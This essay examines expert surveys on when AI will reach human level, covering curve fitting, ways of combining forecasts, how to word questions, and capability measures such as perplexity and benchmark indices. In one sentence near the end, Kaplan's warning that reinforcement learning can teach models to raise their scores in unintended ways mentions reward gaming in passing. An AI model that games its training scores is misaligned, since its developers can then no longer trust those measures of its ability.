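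ESPAI probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that these companies publish less and less at the six venues, so fewer of their researchers are on the list, and the 2023 comparison suggests that industry researchers on the list are less likely to reply. Including more of them would probably make the dates earlier, since academics were the more sceptical group when Field and colleagues interviewed researchers about explosive growth. But the average would not change much. If company staff made up another 5% of the sample and expected HLMI ten years sooner than everyone else, the combined date would be about six months earlier. Their absence matters more to readers who think that people with access to unreleased models know something the rest of the field doesn't.

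LEAP lets readers compare experts with people who know less about AI. On METR's measure of task length, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, but the public not until 2037. Yet the public's forecast for the end of 2026 was almost the same as the other groups'. The public's forecasts imply one doubling in eight months, then less than one and a half doublings in the next ten years. A respondent who knew how steadily the measure had been rising would need a reason to expect such a sharp slowdown. Many members of the public may simply have felt that a full day's work was a long way off.

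### Which expertise counts

The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on eight-hour tasks and, by a small margin, on AGI (median dates of 2047 and 2050 respectively). The two groups have disagreed much more sharply about catastrophe. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Grace and colleagues summarise, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

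Superforecasters have good forecasting records, which are better evidence of skill than a list of publications. Grace and colleagues themselves cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly. But superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within a few years, and they have underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts did. Skill at weighing evidence also helps less when a forecaster doesn't know which evidence matters. A researcher may understand why a training method is about to stop working, though a good forecaster may know how often such predictions of failure turn out wrong.

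The forecasts also require several kinds of knowledge. To predict when HLMI will arrive, a respondent has to judge what software will be able to do, what robots will cost and how those costs compare with wages. A machine-learning researcher has an advantage on the first but perhaps not on the others. LEAP's mix of specialists suits such questions better than ESPAI's list of authors, but each panelist still has to answer the parts outside their own field.

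In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Katja Grace gives another reason for asking AI researchers, which is that people are interested in what they think. AI Impacts adds that commentators used to assure the public that nobody who works in AI was worried. Testing a claim like that requires a representative sample of the field, whether or not the respondents forecast well. But a government that wants the most accurate date would do better with a small group of proven forecasters who can question specialists, even if the group isn't representative.

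## How many answers become one forecast

In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,714 AI researchers gave usable answers about HLMI, each consisting of three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, averaged the curves at every year, and reported 2047, the year the average passes 50%.

Grace and colleagues first cleaned the data, because respondents typed their numbers freely. If someone wrote "2033" where the survey asked for a number of years, the researchers changed it to 10. They discarded 555 answers in which the probability fell as time passed, because the chance that an event has happened by a given date can't be lower for a later date. Some of these respondents had probably split 100% among three separate periods. The researchers replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years, whereas in 2022 they had used the largest number that any other respondent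 gave. They found that the 2023 results didn't depend on the exact figure. Together, the filters removed at most 8% of the 17,793 answers about timing.

### Fitting a curve to three points

AI Impacts needs a whole curve for each person because half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. It can average the two kinds of answer only after converting both to curves. Curves also let it compare survey rounds, since "in 20 years" meant 2042 in one survey and 2043 in the next.

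The curve is a gamma distribution, for which the probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

F(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫ *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*) d*x*, with *x* running from 0 to *t*/θ.

The number *k* sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total 100%. Every gamma curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey and approaches 100% over time. If a respondent gives HLMI a 30% chance of never arriving, the curve can only put that 30% in the very distant future.

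Adamczewski objects that AI Impacts has never justified its choice of the gamma distribution. Epoch AI also used gamma curves to fill in missing years in published AI forecasts, and warned that doing so has "an important subjective component".

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so two points determine it, and a third fits only by chance. The median answers for HLMI in the fixed-probabilities format nearly fit. They were 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50, and the gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% between years 52 and 53. But a respondent might give the same first two answers and put 90% at 200 years, because they think the wait will be long if current methods fail. The curve through the first two points reaches 99.998% by year 200, so no gamma curve passes through all three.

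### What happens to the 10% and 90% answers

When a curve can't match every answer, the analyst needs a rule for deciding which misses are worst. This rule is called a loss function, and the computer chooses the curve with the lowest total loss. Let *pᵢ* be the probability in a respondent's *i*th answer and *qᵢ* the fitted curve's probability for the same year. AI Impacts used the squared error,

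L = Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)².

With this rule, a miss of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the error wherever it occurs. Changing a respondent's 50% to 60% adds as much error as changing 90% to 100%, although the second change turns doubt into certainty. For the respondent who answered 200 years, the fit with the least error matches the first two answers almost exactly but not the third.

Adamczewski found that where the gamma curve fitted the survey data badly, it usually matched two answers well and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer, never the 50% one. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplied the odds by 777.

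Adamczewski prefers the log loss,

L = −Σ [*pᵢ* log *qᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*) log(1 − *qᵢ*)].

The second logarithm grows without limit as *qᵢ* approaches 100%, so a curve that nears certainty where the respondent left 10% doubt gets a heavy penalty. Fitting 99.98% to an answer of 90% raises the loss above the minimum for that answer by more than 25 times as much as fitting 60% to an answer of 50%. A gamma curve fitted by log loss still can't pass through three arbitrary points, but it misses all of them moderately instead of missing one completely.

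Adamczewski also tried "flexible" curves, which pass through all three answers exactly. The method for building them is proprietary, but the fitted curves are public.

Adamczewski informally estimates that minimizing squared error fits more than 15% of the replies extremely badly. Yet using a different loss function or flexible curves hardly changes the combined forecast, and Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why. Part of the reason must be that a curve at 100% where the respondent said 90% is only ten percentage points too high. If 15% of the curves had that error in the same year, the average would be 1.5 points too high. Better fits are still useful for studying individual respondents.

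### Combining the curves

How the curves are combined matters far more. In an invented example with three respondents, Ines expects HLMI soon and puts the 50% point at 10 years, Jonas puts it at 30, and Kofi, who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive, puts it at 1,000,000.

Averaging the three answers gives 333,347 years, which is Kofi's answer divided by three plus 13 years from Ines and Jonas combined. Extreme answers also dominate the mean in the real data. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent put the 50% point for FAOL at 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000. If "never" counts as 100,000,000 years, fewer than one respondent in a hundred giving that answer can produce a mean of that size. A date can be arbitrarily late but not earlier than today, so no equally extreme early answers can balance the late ones.

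Averaging probabilities at each year avoids the problem, because Kofi can't go below 0%. The table compares this mean with two alternatives.

| Years after the survey | Ines | Jonas | Kofi | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 30 | 90% | 50% | 0.1% | 47% | 50% | 17% |
| 60 | 99% | 90% | 0.1% | 63% | 90% | 49% |

For the same set of opinions, the mean passes 50% after about 36 years, the median after 30, and the geometric mean of odds just after 60.

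The mean is the chance you would get by picking one of the three at random and believing them, so Kofi's answer always counts for a third. Even when Ines and Jonas are certain, the mean can't reach 80% until Kofi's own probability reaches 40%, which by Kofi's forecast takes hundreds of thousands of years.

The median takes the middle probability, which here is always Jonas's. Ines and Kofi affect it only by being on opposite sides of him, however extreme their answers are. The median is below the mean at year 10 and above it at year 60, so it produces a steeper curve, which implies more confidence about timing. Adamczewski found that the two curves cross in the same way for HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations.

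The median also gives the same curve whether an analyst takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. Adamczewski suspected this was a theorem but had no proof. The proof is short for an odd number of respondents with steadily rising curves. The middle probability at year *t* is at least *p* exactly when more than half of the respondents' curves have reached *p* by year *t*, which is also exactly when the middle year for *p* is no later than *t*.

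The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, then multiplies the odds and takes the *n*th root:

O = [Π *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)]^(1/*n*), and the combined probability is O/(1 + O).

Very small and very large probabilities strongly affect this method's result. If Kofi's 0.1% became 0.001%, the result for year 60 would fall from 49% to 17%, while the mean would stay at 63%. This sensitivity is an advantage if Kofi has good reasons to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand, but a serious fault if Kofi just typed a small number. A single answer of 0% makes the result zero, unless another respondent answers 100%, in which case the result is undefined.

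Adamczewski couldn't use the method directly because too many ESPAI respondents give 0% or 100%, or have fitted curves that come very close to those values. The method can work on other data. Atkinson fitted gamma curves to a different set of AGI forecasts, combined them this way, and got results close to the original ones, with a 50% chance of AGI by 2043.

For ESPAI, Adamczewski first had to limit the extreme probabilities, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1%. The resulting forecast depends largely on the limits chosen. Its curve roughly matches that of the ordinary mean only if the limits are about 10% and 90%. Adamczewski considers those limits far too strict, since half of the respondents were asked about a 10% and a 90% chance.

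Surveys can also seem to disagree because one reports a median and another a mean. Müller and Bostrom reported the median of their respondents' dates, which was 2075 for a 90% chance of their version of HLMI. ESPAI's fixed-probabilities respondents in 2023 gave a similar median date for a 90% chance, 50 years away, or 2073. The 2023 ESPAI curve makes the later group look much less sure, since it doesn't reach even 80% until 2110, but much of that apparent doubt comes from averaging in the sceptics and the fixed-years answers.

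### The 2023 data analysed again

Adamczewski's reanalysis appeared in December 2024. AI Impacts, which organised the survey, recommends it in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and Adamczewski reports that the organisers plan to use the new code for later rounds. The code, published as *espai* under the username tadamcz, lets anyone choose among five families of curve, three loss functions and five ways of combining answers.

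Adamczewski's preferred version uses flexible curves and the median, and it merges the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast. The third row below is a rough estimate of the effect of merging the answers while still using the mean. It is based on straight lines between published points and is not Adamczewski's.

| Questions and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
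| Tasks (HLMI), gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL), gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, mean (rough estimate) | About 2037 | About 2080 | Well after 2110 |
| Both merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The choice between asking about tasks and asking about occupations affects the forecast most, far more than the choice of statistical method. It changes the 50% date by 63 years and the 80% date by more than seven centuries. Merging the two questions accounts for essentially all of the 50% date's move from 2047 to 2073, since merging them under the old method would have given a similar date.

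Of the statistical choices, replacing the mean with the median has by far the largest effect, mainly at the ends of the forecast. With the median, the merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than the forecast for either question alone, which would be impossible with the mean. In 2110 the separate curves for the two questions are at 80% and 50%, so their mean is only 65%.

The year 2843 shows how determined sceptics affect the mean. Adamczewski found that by 2500 most respondents' curves for FAOL are close to certainty, but a sizeable minority are still low enough to hold the average down. The calculation can therefore produce 2843 even if no respondent expects anything to happen that year.

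Adamczewski chose the median because it works the same way for years and probabilities, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. The mean is arguably better here. If a fifth of researchers doubt that machines will ever do every job, a combined forecast of 80% or 90% for early next century hides doubts that a reader would want to know about. But the median better shows what a typical researcher thinks.

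### Why 2110 and not 2116

The FAOL date in Adamczewski's table differs by six years from the 2116 that Grace and colleagues reported, though both supposedly come from the same method. Adamczewski doesn't explain the difference. The HLMI dates agree, so a basic difference in method is unlikely.

The most likely explanation is a small difference in the data or the fitting that a flat curve magnified. Adamczewski rewrote the software from scratch because the old analysis depended on someone running pieces of code by hand in an undocumented order. Grace and colleagues' published account of the data cleaning is also inconsistent. It gives the number of people excluded for falling probabilities as 206 in one place and 196 in another, and the number of HLMI answers as both 1,714 and 1,712.

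Such details hardly matter where a curve is steep, but the FAOL curve takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50% and another 733 to reach 80%. Six years correspond to three percentage points at the first average rate and a quarter of a point at the second. The slope around 2110 lies between the two, so a discrepancy of a point or two would be enough to shift the date by six years, and the last digit of "2116" is therefore not meaningful.

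### One figure or two

Adamczewski's main argument for merging is that readers will remember a single number whatever the organisers do, and giving them two lets them choose which one. Of the first 20 works that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave both. The sample is tiny, but the press has also favoured HLMI, as in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

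A second argument for combining answers to different wordings is consistency. AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, even though one format gives a wait for HLMI twice as long as the other. Anyone who thinks such answers should never be combined should also object to the 2047 forecast and ask for four dates instead of two.

But the two formats certainly concern the same event, while HLMI and FAOL may not. Grace and colleagues keep HLMI and FAOL separate partly because respondents may see less connection between tasks and occupations than the definitions imply. If respondents were forecasting two different events, 2073 is a forecast of neither, and it falls 26 years after one group's midpoint and 37 years before the other's. Merging also hides the gap between the midpoints, which is the kind of sensitivity to wording that AI Impacts makes a point of reporting.

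The weights are also arbitrary. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, but Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers so that both counted equally. Weighting by the number of answers would move the rough merged date under the mean from about 2080 to the late 2060s. Equal weights make sense for two equally good measurements of the same thing, but nobody knows whether the two questions are equally good.

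Another question in the survey gives weak evidence on this. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they joined it, and Grace and colleagues assumed that each person's rate of progress would stay constant. Someone whose area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would get a figure of 20 years. The median was 19 years, close to the 24-year wait for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This is a reason to give HLMI more weight. But an area such as speech recognition can reach human level while machines still can't do most jobs, so the wait for one area needn't match the wait for HLMI.

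A merged date doesn't prevent selective reading either. The forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* uses the merged figures of 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The first date is 17 years later than the HLMI date for the same chance, but the second is seven years earlier. Both are earlier than the FAOL dates, so the title is wrong for readers who had heard only the FAOL dates. For a reader who will remember one thing, "2047 or 2116, depending on the wording" is hardly longer than a merged date and represents what researchers said more accurately.

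### The disagreement behind a date

Adamczewski has a stronger case for recommending that any summary show how widely respondents differ. In the merged forecast, the chance of automation by 2048 is 20%. The middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%, so a quarter put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 60% or more. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%.

Some of this spread comes from the wording, because the merged data include people who answered different questions in different formats. Most of it would remain even if everyone had answered the same question in the same format. Among respondents who saw the HLMI question in the fixed-years format, the middle 70% of answers for the chance of HLMI within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%.

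The average FAOL forecast can describe a view that few respondents hold. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. A combined probability of 40% would fall between the two clusters and should not be read as the typical researcher's estimate.

The survey's published charts make it easy to miss how much respondents disagree. The narrow shaded band around the combined curve shows how precisely a sample of this size measures the average. Grace and colleagues state that the band shrank in 2023 because the sample grew, not because researchers came to agree. A band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

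Much of the certainty at the top of the range for 2103 comes from the fitted curves, since nobody answered a question about that year. A commenter on the forum post remarked that people who are 100% certain of automation by 2103 don't seem like experts, and the post's author agreed that they must be overconfident. But the longest period in the fixed-years format was 40 years for HLMI, and at least 85% of those respondents gave a probability of 95% or less. In the other format, about 15% of respondents expected a 90% chance of HLMI within 15 years, and almost any smooth curve through such an answer is indistinguishable from 100% after 80 years. Some of the certainty did come from respondents, since more than a quarter wrote 100% when asked whether machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073.

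Researchers seem to underestimate how much they disagree with each other. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much".

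## How to write a technical question that experts read alike

Two experts who give dates 40 years apart may disagree about AI, or they may have understood the question differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the apparent disagreement over timelines to differing definitions, but adds that people with the same definitions, training and data still reach very different conclusions. A good question should therefore prevent differences in interpretation, but it won't make experts agree on the date.

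Decision analysts check a question's wording with what is usually called the clarity test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, but can't read the question writer's mind, could answer it without asking what it means. The HLMI question fails because a clairvoyant who knew the price and performance of every machine in 2045 would still have to ask whose wages to compare the prices with.

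### What the wording has to settle

A question about AI surpassing people has to specify eight things. The lines below are examples, and another survey might reasonably choose different values.

| What to fix | A line that fixes it | The failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | "All tasks in the 2025 O*NET list of job tasks, including physical ones" | Some respondents picture only software, others robots as well |
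| Human comparator | "The median person paid to do the task in 2025, working without AI" | The standard rises as AI tools make people better at their jobs |
| Margin | "At most a tenth as many serious errors" | "Vastly better" means twice as good to one person and a thousand times to another |
| Cost and time | "For no more than the person's pay, and at least as fast" | A system that needs a year and a billion dollars counts as better |
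| Human help | "Someone may set the task once, but not steer the work or pick the best result" | The machine gets credit for a joint effort |
| Possible or deployed | "Someone has shown a working system, whether or not anyone sells it" | Some respondents add years for regulators and customers |
| Background assumptions | "Allow for war, regulation and anything else that could slow AI" | Some forecast the real world, others a world where nothing goes wrong |
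| Rule for settling | "Five specialists, named in advance, decide by the following June" | People with opposite forecasts both claim to have been right |

The margin needs a number because experts interpret words like "vastly" differently. Granger Morgan, who has spent decades asking scientists to estimate probabilities, asked members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory board what "likely" meant. The lowest probability they would call "likely" differed between members by a factor of about 10,000. There is no reason to expect AI researchers to agree more closely on what "vastly" means.

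A question that puts a number on the margin also has to state how often the machine must succeed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete 12-hour tasks half the time. At an 80% success rate, the record in late April was 1.5 hours. A respondent asked when AI will "do a day's programming" could therefore truthfully answer "already" or "not yet", depending on the success rate they assume.

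Respondents who are shown all eight lines may misread the question, as at least one superforecaster misread LEAP's long scenario question. It helps to state the question in one sentence, list the conditions under it, and repeat the sentence just above the answer box. The organisers can also check that respondents understand the conditions before they forecast, for example by asking whether a machine that costs twice a worker's wage would count. People who get this wrong can reread the conditions, and their share is worth publishing with the results.

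### Testing the wording

For the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts tested its new questions in several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others. The interviewees took the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant and how they were working out an answer.

Survey researchers call this cognitive interviewing. They often use the psychologist Roger Tourangeau's account of how people answer questions, in which a person understands the question, recalls what is relevant, forms a judgement and fits it to the answer format. An HLMI forecast can go wrong at any of these steps, and because the final answers look alike, the error shows only when respondents talk through their reasoning. One respondent may take "unaided" to rule out electricity from a human-run power station, while another understands the question but never thinks of robots. A third may think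 HLMI is probably about thirty years away but enter a number that implies sixty.

Interviewers also use prepared probes, such as "Which workers did you have in mind?" Asking whether the question was clear achieves little, because someone who has misread it usually thinks it was. For questions about AI, borderline cases would be a more precise probe. Testers could read descriptions of five invented systems, including one that can do everything except plumbing and one that beats every surgeon at ten times the cost, and say which meet the definition. If testers disagree about which systems qualify, survey respondents will too.

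A handful of interviews will usually catch common misreadings but can easily miss rare ones. If 20% of researchers misread a phrase in the same way, the chance that at least one of ten testers misreads it that way is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If only 5% misread it, the chance falls to 40%, and the organisers would need about 45 testers to reach 90%.

Interviews also can't show whether a misreading changes the results. To find out, the organisers have to give the old and new wordings to different random groups. Floyd Fowler used both methods in a 1992 study of health questions. Test interviews had shown that people disagreed about whether "butter" included margarine. When Fowler told a new group to leave margarine out, the share who said they never ate butter rose from about a third to more than half.

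The groups must be fairly large. If about half the people in each group expect an event by some date, chance can easily produce a difference between two identical wordings of eight percentage points with 300 people per group, or 14 points with 100. AI Impacts keeps its alternative wordings from round to round, so it can pool the evidence over time. A difference between wordings doesn't show which one people read as intended, so the organisers need the interviews too.

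Consistency checks find errors that respondents can correct themselves. Anyone who gives AI a 40% chance of beating the best surgeons by 2040 must give it at least a 40% chance of beating the median surgeon by then. An online form could point out conflicting answers immediately and let the respondent change either one. In Morgan's interviews with climate scientists, which lasted several hours, the interviewer could do this in person and also ask for reasons. ESPAI can't spend hours on each of 2,000 people, but it could interview 30 of them after the survey and see whether they change their forecasts.

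### Ready-made scales of human-level AI

Organisers could borrow a definition instead of writing their own. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI by the share of skilled adults it outperforms. A program that writes French is therefore compared with people who know French. "Competent" AI reaches the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, while "superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. The framework separates AI that reaches a level in one area from AI that reaches it across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It rates what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

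A survey could use this scale to ask for four dates instead of one, and the gaps between them would show how fast each expert expects AI to improve. Someone who puts "competent" in 2030 and "superhuman" in 2032 expects much faster progress than someone who puts them in 2030 and 2070, but both would give the same answer to a question about the median worker. However, Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include and how many of them a general system must master, so a survey would still have to supply a list. The scale also has no levels above "superhuman", so a chess program that narrowly beats the world champion gets the same rating as one that never loses a game.

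*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, lists the abilities to test, which Morris and colleagues don't. It defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking, and divides that thinking into ten abilities based on a standard theory from intelligence testing. They include mathematics, reading and writing, visual processing and long-term memory, and each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%.

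The question "When will a system score 95%?" passes the clarity test far better than "When will AI reach human level?" But a system can score high despite a serious gap. One with perfect marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, yet it would be a poor colleague because it would forget each day's work by the next morning. The definition also excludes physical skill and cost, and its standard is a well-educated adult, not a specialist such as a surgeon. A survey could use it to ask when AI will reach broad mental competence, but not when AI will replace workers.

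### Measuring against real people

Both frameworks depend on knowing how well people perform, but often nobody has measured this carefully. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used in AI testing and found that many were too weak or too poorly described to support a claim that AI had outperformed people.

Settling a survey question about "the best human experts" requires testing many people. If *n* people drawn at random from a profession attempt a task, the best of them will, on average, be at the *n*/(*n* + 1) quantile of the profession. The best of three is at about the 75th percentile, and testers need 99 people for the best to reach the 99th.

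*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is one of the most careful comparisons so far of how well AI and human experts design experiments and interpret the results. It used eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. The model never wrote code. It described each experiment to a second AI, which carried it out, and the human experts worked through the same second AI. The model and each expert had 40 hours on one high-end chip. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they were paid to read up on the field beforehand.

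Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. An average of three of the 24 people attempted each task, so Opus 5.5 did not necessarily beat the best of all 24. If those who attempted a task were typical of the pool, Opus 5.5 beat someone at roughly the pool's 75th percentile. The comparison was still strict on the models in one way, because it used each model's average over six runs but the best human attempt.

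The benchmark also shows why a question has to say what unit "better" is measured in. The leading models have doubled their advantage every 3.0 months since December 2025 when it is measured by computing saved. They have improved at a steady rate since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months, when the final score alone is counted. Respondents who agree completely about the future could give very different dates for AI "ten times better than experts" if they had different units in mind.

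Once the unit is fixed, a survey could ask when a model will match the experts while using a tenth of their computing. Going from 2.3 to 10 takes 2.1 doublings, or about six months at the recent pace and two and a half years at the pace before December 2025. The answers would show whether researchers expect the acceleration to last, and those expectations could be proved wrong quite soon.

They wouldn't show when AI will replace researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone the problem to solve, so choosing a worthwhile problem played no part. They also provided a quick and reliable score. When they withheld it on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts had worked with the score while the model had not. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a truly new component,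 but neither did the experts' submissions, so doing well on these tasks may not require originality.

Cost comparisons also need a baseline. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's run cost $9,123, but a single price ratio can mislead. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which AI and people buy the same amount of improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where people had spent very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The best of six AI models had a horizon of about $3,300, meaning that it bought more improvement than people did below that budget and less above it. "More cheaply than human workers" can be true of a small improvement and false of a large one in the same job, so a cost clause has to specify how much work the money must buy.

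### Yardsticks beyond human level

Human baselines become less useful once AI is far ahead of everyone. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that doesn't involve people. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that laboratories should track how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor AI better.

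A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ log *pᵢ*,

and lower is better. On OpenAI's test set, which is its own internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving major open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the change from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean, e⁻ᴸ) rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

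A survey could ask when a model will reach 0.70, and the answer could be checked against the record, but we would learn little about human performance from it. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans are worse at predicting the next token than even small language models. AI surpassed human performance on this measure years ago, when it could barely hold a conversation.

The scale also doesn't show how much better one model is than another, because some text is unpredictable and nobody knows the lowest possible score. To take two hypothetical values, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of its avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.60, but about a sixth if it is 0.30. Pachocki acknowledges this problem, and also that laboratories use different test data and that perplexity doesn't reflect gains made after the first stage of training.

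That last weakness is central to the reply by Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* calls the measure an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit. The measure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that then trains it to solve problems. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

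| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also warns that companies could game a perplexity limit, or respond to it by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to raise their scores in unintended ways. These problems matter less for a survey than for a rule, since no company will redesign a model to affect a forecast. But the gains that perplexity misses matter just as much for both. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the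 same on perplexity. Over that period, by METR's estimates, the length of software task that AI could complete grew from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. A perfect 2023 forecast of perplexity at the end of 2025 would have missed nearly all of that change.

Kaplan would rely on several measures together, including the benchmark index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explains the method behind such an index. It gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, then finds the values that best reproduce the known scores. This puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. If people took the tests too, a survey could ask when AI will be 30 points above the best of them on the index. But nobody could say whether 30 points is "vastly" better. Equal steps on the index needn't be equal steps in ability, according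 to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the lack of a good axis for AI capability, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 needn't equal the step from 115 to 130.

### One vague question rewritten as three

ESPAI's superintelligence question, rephrased to ask for a date, is "When will AI be vastly better than humans at all professions?" The wording mixes quality with cost, and desk work with physical work. The three replacements below are original examples that no survey has used. In each, the machine must work without help once someone has set the task, and a demonstration is enough to meet the standard. Respondents should account for possible war and regulation in their forecasts, and judges named in advance settle disputes.

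The first is about the quality of desk work:

> By what year is there a 50% chance that AI will win at least 90% of blind comparisons with top specialists in at least 45 of these 50 desk occupations?

The organisers draw the 50 occupations at random and print the list. In each occupation, clients compare real assignments done by the AI with those done by people whom colleagues rank in the top tenth, given the same time and budget. A win rate replaces the word "vastly", and all the experts have the same human competitors in mind. But a win rate depends on clients noticing the difference, so in work such as translation even a perfect machine might win only about half the time. The question also omits work that lasts for months, such as teaching a class for a school year.

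The second is about the cost of physical work:

> By what year is there a 50% chance that machines will do a full day's work in each of these ten physical occupations as well as the median worker does, at a cost of one tenth of that worker's pay?

The list might include plumber, cook and care assistant. If a worker earns $240 a day, the machine can cost at most $24 a day, including energy, repairs and a share of its purchase price. Respondents then have to consider motors and spare parts, which they could overlook under the original wording. But their answers would not cover machines that fall short of the threshold. A machine that costs a fifth of a plumber's wage would not count, even though it would put most plumbers out of work.

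The third is about going far beyond the best people:

> By what year is there a 50% chance that AI will match the best result of ten leading researchers on each of 20 new AI research problems, using a hundredth of the computing power?

This scale has no ceiling, and the answer bears directly on whether AI could speed up its own development. If TasteVal's results carried over, going from 2.3 to 100 would take 5.4 doublings, or 16 months at the recent pace and over six years at the earlier pace. Beating the best of ten people on every problem would take longer. The question doesn't cover choosing the problems or any science in which experiments have to wait for patients or a harvest.

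The organisers should still give the original wording to a random part of the sample. This would let them track answers across surveys, and comparing the dates given under the old and new wordings would suggest which of the three events researchers have in mind when they read "vastly better".

### When precision misleads

All three events could happen while AI remained unable to teach a class or run a hospital ward. Critics of precise questions fear that a survey will replace the change people care about with something easier to measure, and that readers won't notice. This has happened with benchmarks. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. Correctly forecasting that result would not have helped a publisher predict when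 to expect an AI editor.

A measurable proxy will tend to be met before the change it represents, so its date will look too early to anyone waiting for that change. This is because testers, as Lee notes, choose tasks that are self-contained and easy to check, while much real work depends on other people and has goals that shift along the way. AI companies also train on whatever is easy to check.

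Exact wording can also make a poor measurement look reliable. METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. *How to game the METR plot* complains that 14 test items, on publicly known topics, shaped much of the debate about AI in 2025. If a survey used such an estimate to settle its question, the threshold would be exact, but it would be hard to tell whether an AI had crossed it.

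The critics also have a point about distant dates, because a list of occupations from 2025 may describe hardly any of the work people do in 2060, whereas "better than humans at all professions" will still mean something.

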